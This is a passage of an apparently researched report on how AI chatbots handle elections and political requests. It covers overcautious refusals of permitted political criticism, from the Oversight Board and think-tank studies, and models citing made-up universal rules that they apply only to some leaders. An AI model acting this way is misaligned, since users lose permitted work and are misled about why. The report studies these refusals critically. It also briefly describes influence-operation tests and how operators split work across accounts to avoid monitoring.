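Pointing voters to an official source avoids some of the drawbacks of both refusing and answering. In 2024 Democracy Reporting International recommended that chatbots reply only with links to electoral authorities. Google did something similar in February 2026, when it switched from written answers to lists of links, and States United compared the two. The written answers averaged 225 words and named the state's official election site 55.6% of the time. The new replies had nine words of fixed text and an average of 9.6 links, up from 3.7, but none recommended the official site. This is partly because they had no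 other text in which to recommend it, but voters still have to work out which of roughly ten unexplained links to trust.

A link therefore helps most when the product picks the right office and describes what the voter will find there. Before the switch, AI Overviews named the state site in every answer about polling places, but in only half of answers to other questions. States United says this is because chatbots don't have voters' addresses, so they have to send voters to the official lookup tool.

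Companies can also put official data into the answer, as Google and OpenAI now do through the nonprofit Democracy Works. Anthropic instead shows a banner beside Claude's answer, with a link to Democracy Works' voting guide and a warning that Claude may be out of date. A voter can therefore still read a wrong deadline next to a link to the correct one. Official data also covers only part of what people ask, since an election office can supply a registration deadline but won't compare two candidates' tax plans.

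Even a redirect to an official source can mislead if a product uses it for some questions but not for similar ones. On 28 October 2026, six days before the midterms, Google's AI Mode named Trump as the winner of the 2016 and 2024 presidential elections. In *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will*, Katz (2026) found that AI Mode sent users who asked about 2020 to the National Archives and the Federal Election Commission, while the Gemini app named Joe Biden. Trump has long claimed that the 2020 election was stolen from him, so AI Mode's advice to look up the result made a settled fact seem open.

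Google said its systems check election answers against news articles or Associated Press data for recent races and against historical records for older ones. In a statement quoted by Bickerton (2026) in *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election*, it said there was a "technical gap" for 2020 and for the 2022 Senate races. If so, AI Mode gave a referral because it couldn't verify the answer, which would normally be a sensible precaution.

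In *Why Wouldn’t Google’s AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*, Molloy (2026) thought this plausible but noted that Google had not explained why people connecting through Canada or Taiwan got a direct answer. Nobody outside Google could check whether the cause was a fault or a decision. By that evening, AI Mode was again naming Biden as the winner.

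## Refusals of political criticism that no published rule requires

Google announced that Gemini would decline election questions, but AI models also refuse some political requests that no announced rule prohibits. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) measured such refusals by asking ten models to criticise governments and leaders. The Board, a group of outside experts, reviews Meta's decisions about content on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust and made one of the models tested, but had no role in the research.

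### How the Oversight Board tested ten models

In March 2026 the Board sent seven requests to models from six companies: Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. In two, it asked for critical material, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. In three, it asked for a yes-or-no opinion on whether a leader or institution had done a good job, deserved the user's support or gave people good reasons to protest. In the last two, it asked for an argument justifying violence against the leader or institution and a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence.

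The requests concerned ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey have laws against criticising the authorities and actively enforce them. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US either have no such laws or rarely enforce them. Each place had four targets: a named leader, a high office, a governing institution or ruling party, and the government in general. Every request was made five times, for a total of 14,000 attempts. Of these, 476 failed for technical reasons, leaving 13,524 responses.

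The Board accessed the models through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services and switched off those services' content filters, so the refusals almost certainly came from the models themselves. But a chatbot's maker can add its own instructions and filters, as Google did with its election block in the Gemini app, so its users may see more or fewer refusals than the Board did.

Reviewers labelled a sample of responses by hand, and the Board used these labels to build a classifier for each request. Evasion counted as refusal, including flyers that praised their target or stayed neutral. On 390 other responses, the classifiers agreed with human reviewers 97% of the time. They missed five refusals and wrongly marked five other responses as refusals.

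### What the models refused

Models refused critical material more than twice as often when it concerned a restrictive place, but this gap did not appear for the other requests:

| Request | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Critical flyer or limerick | 14% | 34% |
| Yes-or-no opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Material involving violence | 94% | 92% |

The models refused to give opinions about sensitive countries and other countries at equal rates. This counts against the explanation that they simply avoided sensitive countries, because they should then have refused more opinions about those countries too. Individual models differed widely. Grok 4 Fast, Llama 4 Maverick and the two DeepSeek models almost never refused to give an opinion, while Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash were the most reluctant. The Board thinks developers probably chose these settings,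 because most models were consistent across countries.

The opinions themselves still differed by country. Models more often advised users to support permissive governments, but they also more often answered that there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive ones. When models gave that answer, their written reasoning mentioned risk 57% of the time for restrictive places and 12% of the time for permissive ones.

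The gap in refusals of critical material came from only some of the models:

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

For the overall averages to reach 14% and 34%, the other two models, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 mini, must together have refused roughly 45% of requests about permissive places and two-thirds of those about restrictive ones.

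A company's usage policy can't be the whole explanation for these refusals. Of Google's two models, Gemini 3 Flash wrote every flyer and limerick, while Gemini 3 Pro refused almost a third of the requests about restrictive places.

Local law doesn't fully explain the pattern either. Taiwan protects free speech, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. For Claude Opus 4.1, the figures were 82.5% and 47.5%. The Board also gives Taiwan figures for the other companies' models, but some seem mislabeled, since they don't match the models' overall rates.

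Each percentage in the table of models is based on up to 200 responses, but those responses came from only two prompts. Repeating a prompt five times shows how consistently a model answers it but doesn't test other wordings. The Board estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 27, so the direction of the difference is much more certain than its size. Some of the models were also months old when tested, and their makers have since released newer ones.

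### Policies that applied to some leaders only

Some models explained a refusal by citing a general policy against criticising political leaders, then wrote the same flyer about another leader. The Board found no sign that these policies existed. Its report gives the results for individual leaders, with five requests for a flyer about each:

| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused | Gemini 3 Pro refused | Llama 4 Maverick refused |
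|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump, US | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| King Charles III, UK | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gabriel Boric, Chile | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shigeru Ishiba, Japan | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Lai Ching-te, Taiwan | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdogan, Turkey | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Xi Jinping, China | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| King Vajiralongkorn, Thailand | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write a flyer about Erdogan, and its answer included the sentence "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." But it wrote all ten flyers about Trump and King Charles. When Gemini 3 Pro refused a request about Mohammed bin Salman, it likewise claimed that it could not criticise "specific public figures or heads of state", but it wrote every flyer requested about six of the leaders in the table. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash never refused a flyer. The other eight models each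 sometimes claimed that they could not target particular leaders.

An advertiser whose ad Meta rejects can compare the decision with a published definition, but a user whose request is refused this way gets a rule that sounds official and universal and appears in no policy. A user who believes the rule has little reason to suspect that the model treats some leaders differently from others, or to try again, even though another attempt might succeed.

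Most of these refusals are overblocking by the standard of the companies' published rules. However, the companies tell users to obey local law, so a user in Thailand who asked for a flyer against the king might be breaking the terms of service. That wouldn't explain refusals about Taiwan. DeepSeek also has to follow Chinese regulations. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains that these require AI services to restrict content that threatens state power or national unity. DeepSeek's refusals to criticise China may therefore reflect a published legal rule, even if DeepSeek's answer cites a different rule.

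The Board argues that models extend restrictive laws to users abroad, on the grounds that it sent its requests from Australia. Its example is demonstrators in Brisbane who want to protest against events in China. But the flyer prompt began by placing the protest in the country concerned, and a model normally has no information about where a request comes from. It may have responded as if the user were in Bangkok and could be arrested. Adding the city to the prompt would test the Brisbane case.

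### Why a model's explanation is weak evidence

A model generates its explanation for a refusal like the rest of its answer, as text that fits the context. It has no record of its own training to consult. *Refuse without Refusal* points out that example answers used in safety training can include a rationale along with the refusal. A model trained on such examples may learn to give a rationale whenever it refuses, whether or not that rationale describes the cause of the refusal.

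Comparing responses across countries can show that an explanation for the refusals is incomplete, but it can't identify the real cause. A policy against criticising any leader would have stopped the flyers about Trump, but the models wrote them. The Board chose Turkey because it punishes criticism of the authorities, so Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick should have refused the flyers about Erdogan if they were applying local laws, but both wrote all five. Concern for the user's safety fits the refusals about Thailand better than those about Taiwan.

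The Board says several causes are possible. The model may have learned associations from its training data, or later training meant to shape its behaviour may have had unintended effects. A company may also have restricted some topics deliberately, for instance because of legal risk or government pressure. These causes could combine, and the Board suspects that training data produced some of the weaker patterns and later training produced the more consistent ones.

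It recommends that companies tell users when a law, company policy or government pressure has affected a refusal, and name the restriction. A company could do this for a filter it built on purpose, such as Google's election block. If nobody designed the refusal, the company would first have to find out why it happened, and the model's own explanation wouldn't help much.

### General caution or unequal treatment

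A model may refuse political criticism because it refuses many kinds of requests. *PowerBench* (2026) tested 24 models on requests to gain or shift power and found that models that refused one type of request more often also tended to refuse the others more often, including ordinary control requests. The rank correlations between request types ranged from 0.61 to 0.88, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order. Gemini 3 Flash is an exception in the Board's results, since it refused no flyers but was reluctant to give opinions.

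When a model writes a flyer about one leader but refuses the same flyer about another, general caution can't explain the difference. Pairs of matched prompts are well suited to detecting this, and Anthropic uses pairs from opposing political sides to test Claude. *Poli-Bias* (2026) applied the method to questions about international conflicts. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B refused similar shares of the questions outright, at 21.1% and 22.2%. However, GPT-OSS-120B refused only one side of a pair in 3.8% of cases, compared with 18.0% for the Qwen model.

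By the same reasoning, GPT-5.2's refusals are less troubling than Llama 4 Maverick's in one respect, because GPT-5.2 refused nearly the same share of requests for critical material about both groups of countries. But it refused almost a quarter of the requests about permissive countries, so it was more likely than Llama to refuse a user who wanted a flyer criticizing an elected government.

### Posts and protests

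Models also tend to refuse more often when a request is closer to political action. In the Board's test, they generally refused requests for flyers more often than requests for limericks. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, similarly found more refusals for Facebook posts than for abstract arguments.

For that study, Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) gave the same 64 prompts to eight models in August and September 2025 (512 in total). The prompts covered lawful but disputed positions, such as whether Taiwan is a sovereign state or whether Marine Le Pen's ban from the French presidential election threatens democracy. Some were requests for the arguments that supporters of a position make, and others were requests for a Facebook post promoting it. An answer that contradicted the request counted as a refusal, but one that fulfilled it and added counterarguments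 did not.

| Model | Arguments written (24 prompts) | Facebook posts written (40 prompts) | Posts written by the company's 2024 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100% | 100% | Not tested |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 100% | 93% | Not tested |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 85% | 33% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% | 68% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58% | 0% |
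| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% | Not tested |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% | Not tested |

On average, the models wrote 94% of the arguments and 77% of the posts they were asked for. Only the two Chinese companies' models refused any of the arguments, and those refusals were all on subjects sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre.

A company might reasonably worry more about a post than a summary of arguments, because a post is ready to publish and a summary can attribute views to other people. OpenAI's rule on campaign messages reflects this concern. But the rule doesn't justify refusing to write a single post about whether Taiwan is independent, because that isn't scaled campaign messaging.

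Refusals fell after 2024. In February of that year, Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt (2024) found that six chatbots refused more than 40% of such prompts. Mchangama's think tank repeated the test in 2025 and found a rate of about 25%, he wrote in *People want AI regulation — but they don’t trust the regulators*, an article for the US free-speech group FIRE. In the later eight-model study, overall acceptance rates had risen since 2024 from 36% to 73% for Anthropic, from 46% to 91% for Google and from 71% to 80% for OpenAI. The number of prompts grew between 2024 and 2025, so the choice of questions may explain some of the change.

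Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues asked each question only once and in English. With 40 prompts for posts, a single answer changes a model's score by 2.5 percentage points. They used developer access, but they checked 12 prompts per model by hand in the chat interfaces and saw no significant difference. Developer access is therefore less of a concern for their study, although 12 prompts could easily miss a filter on one narrow subject.

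#### Answers that switch sides

A model can also avoid a request without explicitly refusing it. In *Measuring Free Expression in Generative AI Tools*, a companion study from Princeton University, Greene and Shapiro (2025) used 50 US news headlines to generate 264 opinion questions. They asked four models to argue both yes and no, first as a direct answer and then as a social-media post.

None of the models refused outright. But when asked for a post arguing "no", both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 wrote one arguing "yes" in 22% of cases, compared with only 3% to 4% in direct answers. When asked for a post against keeping $1.1 billion in funding for public broadcasting, DeepSeek wrote one that called public broadcasting "a lifeline for education and culture".

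Greene and Shapiro used GPT-4o to label each answer's position, and its labels matched those of human coders 89% of the time. Rates of a few per cent could be labelling errors. The jump to 22% is harder to attribute to such errors, because the same labeller judged both kinds of answer. Some of the generated questions, such as whether event organisers should always prioritise attendees' safety, also had an implausible opposing side. A company that counted only explicit refusals would have reported a refusal rate of zero for all four models.

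#### Criticism compared with organising

Liu and colleagues gave ten models the same requests, changing only whether they concerned China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. Chinese-developed models refused substantially more often when the request concerned China. In another experiment, refusals depended more on whether the request would help people act together than on whether it supported or opposed the government. Even requests involving peaceful pro-government rallies led to more refusals.

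This resembles earlier findings on Chinese social media, where censors left a lot of criticism online but often removed posts that could bring people onto the streets. The models were less selective and also refused some simple criticism, even though they could distinguish it from organising in a separate test. Better recognition alone would therefore not stop this overblocking.

The models that refused most were not the hardest to get round by rewording a request, so a model can refuse often and still miss many violations. Liu and colleagues don't claim to know what caused the refusals, because Chinese and American models differ in their data and training as well as in the laws that apply to them. Chinese regulation can't explain why Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a larger gap between the two groups of countries than either DeepSeek model in the Board's test.

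### Whether vague policies cause refusals

Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues criticise AI companies' rules on hate speech and disinformation as vague. DeepSeek, for example, prohibits "hateful", "offensive" or "vulgar" content without defining these terms. They argue that users should be able to tell what a company forbids and why, a standard they take from international human rights law.

They assessed the clarity of the rules on six points. For hate speech, these were whom the rule protects, what harm justifies it, what kind of speech it covers and who is exempt. For disinformation, they checked for a definition and a specific harm. They didn't test whether companies with clearer rules had fewer refusals, but their published scores allow a rough comparison:

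| Company | Clarity points met, out of 6 | Prompts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | 3 | 95% |
| Anthropic | 2 | 73% |
| Meta | 1 | 95% |
| Google | 1 | 91% |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 80% |
| OpenAI | 0 | 80% |
| Alibaba | 0 | 53% |

xAI had no rules on either subject, and its model accepted every prompt. Among the other seven companies, the rank correlation between clarity and acceptance is 0.47. It drops to 0.19 without Alibaba, whose refusals may have more to do with Chinese law than with vague wording. Anthropic had clearer rules than all but one of the companies and a lower acceptance rate than all but one. Seven companies are too few to rule out a link, but the data mostly show that vague policies and refusals exist side by side.

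The change over time also suggests that the wording of a company's rules has limited influence on refusals. Anthropic's model wrote none of the requested Facebook posts in 2024 and 58% of them in 2025, though the think tank still considered the company's rules vague. Refusals probably fell because developers changed how they trained the models. The think tank also may not have scored the relevant rules. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt acknowledged in 2024 that policies on other subjects may have contributed to the refusals.

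Vague wording makes refusals harder to judge. If a company forbids "offensive" content and its model declines a post about reparations for slavery, a user can't tell whether the model made a mistake or applied the rule as intended.

### How refusals spread to harmless requests

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied how safety training makes models refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. They took harmful requests from a training set and removed the harmful part. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about opening the cabinet "legally and securely". They then reworded these harmless versions in three stages, making them less like the original at each stage.

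They tested the requests on a version of Meta's Llama 3 from which someone had removed the safety training. One copy then learned only from examples of refusals. Another learned from a mixture in which ordinary, helpful answers carried 80% of the weight:

| Harmless request | Refused before training | Refused after refusals only | Refused after the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original with the harm removed | 4% | 100% | 71% |
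| Slightly reworded | 3% | 100% | 71% |
| Less specific | 3% | 100% | 64% |
| Most distant version | 2% | 96% | 45% |

The model refused less often as the wording moved further from the harmful original, which suggests that it had learned to associate harmless parts of the requests with refusing. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* describes the same process mathematically. Training on one example also changes how the model responds to other prompts, and the size of the change depends on how similarly the model treats the example and the prompt. In one small model, the probability of refusing an entirely normal prompt reached about 10% during the early and middle stages of safety training.

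Xue and colleagues reduced the problem by teaching the model to answer the harmless versions. They found that 248 such examples worked better than about 22,000 general ones. The Llama model refused 96% of a set of school maths problems with the general examples, but only 1% with the 248. However, the share of harmful prompts that got past the model rose from 1.4% to 8% on one set.

Political refusals could arise when a model trained to decline "Make a flyer accusing the president of a murder he didn't commit" also declines "Make a flyer criticising the president." That wouldn't explain why it refuses a flyer about Xi Jinping but writes one about Trump, unless something associated with the country makes the request seem more dangerous. For instance, texts about the Thai king may often mention arrests for insulting him.

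This is only a possible explanation for the Board's results. Xue and colleagues used small, older models and harmful requests in general, and they detected refusals by searching for standard phrases. Commercial developers use more varied training and may already include harmless counterparts. A direct test would be to train copies of one model on different sets of refusals, some with political examples and some without, and then ask each copy for the flyers.

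*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) proposes a simpler check: removing the political content from a prompt and seeing whether the model still refuses. The paper interprets a fall in refusals as a sign of political censorship. But refusals would also fall if the model had accidentally learned to associate political words with harm, so the check can show that political content triggered a refusal but not whether anyone intended it to.

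## Anthropic's change from banning campaign content to banning deception

Until September 2025, Anthropic's usage policy prohibited advocacy for any political position. It now allows open advocacy and prohibits deception. Some of the protest flyers that Claude models refused to write for the Oversight Board in March 2026 would have broken the old policy.

### How the ban grew

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), in force from 15 September 2023, barred only businesses from using Claude for political advocacy, lobbying or "targeted campaigns to influence the outcome of elections or referendums". A separate list for all users prohibited disinformation campaigns.

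Anthropic banned campaign uses out of caution about a new technology. Its *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024) said candidates could not use Claude to build chatbots that pretended to be them, and nobody could use it for targeted political campaigns.

The version of 6 June 2024 extended the ban to every user. Users could not promote "a particular political candidate, party, issue or position", which included asking for votes, money or public support. They also could not lobby officials or try to sway public opinion on specific laws. Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) presented the change as a clearer definition of what the company had always prohibited. Read literally, the ban stopped a student from getting help with a persuasive essay supporting a carbon tax.

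According to Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024), the company took about 100 election-related enforcement actions worldwide that year, from warnings to bans for repeat offenders. The violations it found around the US election were mainly political campaigning, so its current rules may permit much of what it acted against.

### What the 2025 and 2026 revisions changed

Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), published on 15 August, announced that the general ban would end a month later. Users had complained that the "blanket approach" also limited policy research, civic education and political writing. Anthropic still considered AI's influence on democratic processes a prominent risk, but would now prohibit only uses that were deceptive, disrupted those processes or targeted voters.

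Anthropic's rule against "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data" lasted about 14 months. Rijo (2026) compared the old and new policies in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* and found that the rule is missing from the new one, which took effect on 12 November 2026. The rule therefore still applied during the US midterms nine days earlier.

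In the 2026 revision, Anthropic also gathered its scattered rules on fake accounts and hidden sponsors into one section. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explained that state media, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and sham news sites.

The three versions treat typical requests as follows:

| Use of Claude | From June 2024 | From September 2025 | From November 2026 |
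|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining what a ballot measure would do | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Writing the housing charity's signed "Vote yes on Measure 7" | Prohibited | Permitted | Permitted |
| Writing a letter that urges a councillor to support a zoning bill | Prohibited | Permitted | Permitted |
| Fitting a campaign's signed messages to individual voters' profiles | Prohibited | Prohibited | Generally permitted |
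| Sending voters mass automated texts that hide their AI origin | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Writing comments to post under the names of invented residents | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Telling voters the wrong polling date | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Anthropic still limits how campaigns can use voters' data. It forbids users to break privacy laws, track people's online activity without consent, or infer political opinions from biometric data. A campaign that tailors emails to supporters who gave it their details would normally stay within these limits. The policy also prohibits illegal uses, so a campaign in the EU would still have to follow the TTPA's consent rule for targeted online ads. Anthropic can agree on different restrictions with some government customers if it considers the safeguards adequate.

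### A test with 300 legitimate requests

Once a company permits campaign content, a model that refuses to write it is making an error. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) describes a test that counts such errors. The model should decline 300 harmful requests, such as attempts to generate election misinformation, and help with 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign content or civic resources. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 100% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 99.8% of the time, which is one error in 600 if each prompt counted once.

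The legitimate half matters because a model can get a perfect score on harmful requests by refusing everything. These invented models all do equally well on the harmful half:

| Invented model | Harmful requests declined | Legitimate requests fulfilled | Score on harmful half | Score on all 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 300 | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| Refuses whenever a request names a candidate | 300 | 180 | 100% | 80% |
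| Separates the two kinds perfectly | 300 | 300 | 100% | 100% |

A combined score still doesn't always show which kind of error a model makes. A model that scores 90% may have refused 60 legitimate requests or fulfilled 60 harmful ones, so a company should report the results for legitimate and harmful requests separately. This doesn't matter at 100%, but Sonnet's single error could be of either kind.

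Such a test is hardest when the two requests in a pair look alike. "Remind our supporters to vote on Tuesday" and "Tell their supporters to vote on Wednesday" share most of their words, and a model that reacts to election vocabulary will treat them the same way. It would be much easier to tell a request for a stump speech from a request for a forged ballot. In its description, Anthropic doesn't say how closely it matched the prompts.

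### What no errors in 300 can establish

Opus 4.7 refused none of the 300 legitimate requests, but its true refusal rate may be above zero. If the model refuses a share *q* of such requests, the chance of seeing no refusals in 300 independent prompts is (1 − *q*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of *q* at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-q)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

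The refusal rate could therefore be as high as about 1%. If Sonnet's one error was a refused legitimate request, its upper limit is about 1.6%. To lower the limit to 0.1%, Anthropic would need about 3,000 legitimate prompts with no refusals.

A 1% refusal rate would mean 10,000 wrongful refusals per million legitimate requests. Demand also rises sharply when people vote. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai in a one-week sample were about elections or voting. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported a share of more than 5% on Election Day. Even if total traffic had stayed the same, a constant refusal rate would have produced about ten times as many wrongful refusals that day.

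The test is also split evenly between harmful and legitimate requests, which is far from real use. In the same sample, requests that broke the election rules appeared in about 0.002% of conversations. If all of these conversations were about elections, they made up roughly 0.4% of election conversations. A million election conversations would then include about 4,000 violations and 996,000 permitted conversations. A model could score perfectly on the test and still wrongly refuse 1% of permitted conversations in real use. If it also refused every violation, it would make 4,000 correct refusals and 9,960 wrong ones, a precision of 29%. With a wrongful refusal rate of 0.1%, which is also compatible with a perfect score, its precision would be 80%.

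The 0.4% is uncertain because it is based on only about five conversations, or 0.002% of the 250,000 sampled. The true share could easily be a third or twice as large, and any violations that Anthropic's analysis missed would raise it further.

The calculation also assumes that the 300 prompts resemble what people ask. Anthropic based them on how people talk to Claude about elections, but it wrote the rule, set the prompts and reported the scores itself. The requests it counted as legitimate may leave out the cases that its models handle worst, such as the protest flyers that older Claude models often refused to write when the Oversight Board asked for them. Outsiders could check for such gaps if Anthropic released the prompts, as it did for its separate test of whether Claude treats political viewpoints evenly.

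### Influence operations over several turns

Both models did worse when the harmful purpose emerged gradually. Anthropic simulated conversations that followed the tactics of an influence operation step by step, using fake personas, invented content or deceptive amplification. Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Opus 4.7 94%.

A lower score is unsurprising because the early steps of such an operation can look ordinary. A user might first ask what a town's residents complain about, then ask for profiles of 20 fictional residents, and only later ask for comments in each resident's voice. If the model declines at the last step, the user already has the profiles.

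An operator can also try again. If each attempt has an independent 6% chance of success, ten attempts give a 46% chance of at least one success, and at 10% per attempt the chance is 65%. Real attempts are not independent, since a model may refuse the same plan every time, and repeated failures may draw attention to the account. The scores also exclude the extra monitoring and instructions that Anthropic adds once a model is in use.

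Half of the 600-prompt test consists of legitimate requests, but Anthropic's description of this test mentions none. A novelist who wants 20 quarrelling townspeople might have a very similar conversation. A model could raise its score by refusing requests like hers too, and the test would not count those refusals as errors.

Before releasing Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, Anthropic tested for the first time whether models could plan and run an influence operation without human prompting. Its latest models refused nearly every task when safeguards were in place. Without them, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks, and Anthropic judged that both would still need substantial human direction.

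### When the text doesn't show the deception

A user might ask Claude, "Write a short comment supporting Measure 7 from a nurse with two children." The comment is honest if the user is a nurse with two children. The same comment breaks the policy if a consultant plans to post it under an invented name, even if every statement in it about Measure 7 is true.

Counting messages is less useful for enforcing Anthropic's ban on deception than for enforcing OpenAI's rule on scaled campaign messaging, because the number of messages doesn't show whether the nurse exists or who is paying for her comment. A high number, such as one account asking for comments from 40 nurses, is only a reason for suspicion.

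The ban on building tools for deceptive campaigns raises the same difficulty. A developer who wants software that posts to 50 accounts may work for a charity with 50 local branches or for someone posing as 50 different people.

Some deception is visible in the request itself, such as an instruction to make a comment look as if it came from an ordinary resident. Longer tasks may also give Claude more evidence of deception. If a user has it open the accounts, choose the names and post the comments, it has evidence that it would lack if it wrote only the text.

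The policy also prohibits "false or misleading information" about candidates, parties and policies. To apply this, a model must judge whether political claims are accurate and fair, as well as who wrote them. A false polling date is easy to identify. But if a candidate says that her opponent's budget "guts" schools when it cuts their funding by 2%, some readers may call this misleading and others ordinary rhetoric.

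### A bright line or a judgement of harm

A bright-line rule bans a category that people can recognise without judging each case. Companies still differ on whether to have one for campaigning. In June 2026, Bernard found that the search engine Perplexity banned use for political campaigns, while xAI had no clear election policies.

A hypothetical set of 1,000 requests for political messages shows what is at stake. Of these, 20 are for deceptive use and 980 are honest. Under a ban on all advocacy, the model refuses 95% of both kinds. Under a ban on deception, it recognises half of the deceptive requests and wrongly refuses 1% of the honest ones:

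| Result | Ban on all advocacy | Ban on deception |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive requests refused | 19 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Honest requests refused | 931 of 980 | 10 of 980 |
| Precision under the rule's own wording | 100% | 50% |
| Recall under the rule's own wording | 95% | 50% |

The broad ban looks better by its own standard because, under that standard, none of the 931 refused honest requests is an error. It stops nine more deceptive messages than the narrow rule but refuses 921 more honest requests, or about 100 for each additional deceptive message stopped.

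The case for a bright-line ban on campaign content is that the model needs few facts about the user and every party faces the same rule, as with Twitter's ad ban. A ban also makes sense as a temporary precaution while nobody knows how strongly AI-written messages affect voters, which was Anthropic's original argument. But Anthropic's 2024 rule was clear only for candidates and parties. Because it also banned promoting an "issue or position", the model had to classify requests as political or not, the same problem that Twitter and Facebook had with issue ads. A broad ban also doesn't reliably stop a determined deceiver, who can ask for a scene in a novel and copy the dialogue.

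A rule against deception spares honest users but gives the company more discretion. Rijo points out that Anthropic used to act when it "learned" of a violation and may now act when it suspects one, though the policy also added warnings and limits as milder responses. Suspicion is a realistic standard when the proof is outside the conversation, but it makes careful review more important. In 2024, Anthropic had people review suspensions and other severe penalties to prevent false positives.

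The narrower rule is easier to justify for a single post or letter, since a ban would deny help to many honest writers to stop a few dishonest ones. It is harder to justify for personalised campaigning. A candidate could tell tenants about her plan to limit rents and landlords about her plan to cut property taxes. Both messages could be true, signed and labelled as AI-written, but neither group would learn what she had told the other. In 2025 Anthropic grouped voter targeting with activity that was "misleading or invasive". Its current policy generally allows these messages, while OpenAI's guidance prohibits them.

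## Finding political misuse by monitoring accounts

Anthropic and OpenAI also look at what an account does over days or weeks, and at other accounts that behave like it, because a single request rarely shows whether a message is deceptive or how many people will get it. This involves going through users' political conversations.

### From a flag to a ban

Monitoring generally has five steps:

1. **Flagging.** Classifiers check conversations as they happen. Anthropic can run several at once, each looking for a different kind of violation, according to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). Outsiders can also report misuse. For Brazil's 2026 elections, OpenAI directed government authorities to a dedicated portal, and parties and candidates to its general reporting form.
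2. **Grouping.** The company looks at an account's flags together and searches for other accounts with the same habits, such as similar prompts or the same way of connecting. OpenAI calls such a group a cluster.
3. **Investigation.** People examine the flagged activity and compare it with what has appeared in public. Anthropic has a threat intelligence team for coordinated abuse, and OpenAI has an Intelligence and Investigations team.
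4. **Penalty.** The company may warn the user, restrict or suspend the account, or close it.
5. **Appeal.** At Anthropic, a banned user logs in and fills out a form, as Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains. The Safeguards team, which also designs the detection systems, looks into the case.

Refusing individual requests can't replace grouping related accounts. Suppose a company flags any account that asks for more than 500 political messages a week. A consultancy that needs 3,000 comments can avoid being flagged by dividing the work among ten accounts, each asking for 300. The company sees the total only if it connects the accounts. But ten students on one university network, all writing about Measure 7 for the same course, might also look connected.

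Account records can answer some questions about political use only in part:

| Question | What the records may show | What stays outside the service |
|---|---|---|
| How many messages? | Orders for comments in bulk | Copies of a single email sent by mailing software |
| Is the work repeated for different clients? | The same request for 30 candidates | Versions written with another company's model |
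| Does the user have tools for distribution? | Code for logging in to many social media accounts | Software the user already owns, or posting by hand |
| Are several accounts working together? | Near-identical prompts, or shared working documents | Partners who use a different AI provider |
| Who is behind the messages? | A client's name in an uploaded report | The identity of someone who never mentions it |

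The last column matters because operators do combine services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. Operators can also run an open-weight model on their own computers, where no provider monitors them.

### FiscalNote and the Dean Phillips bot

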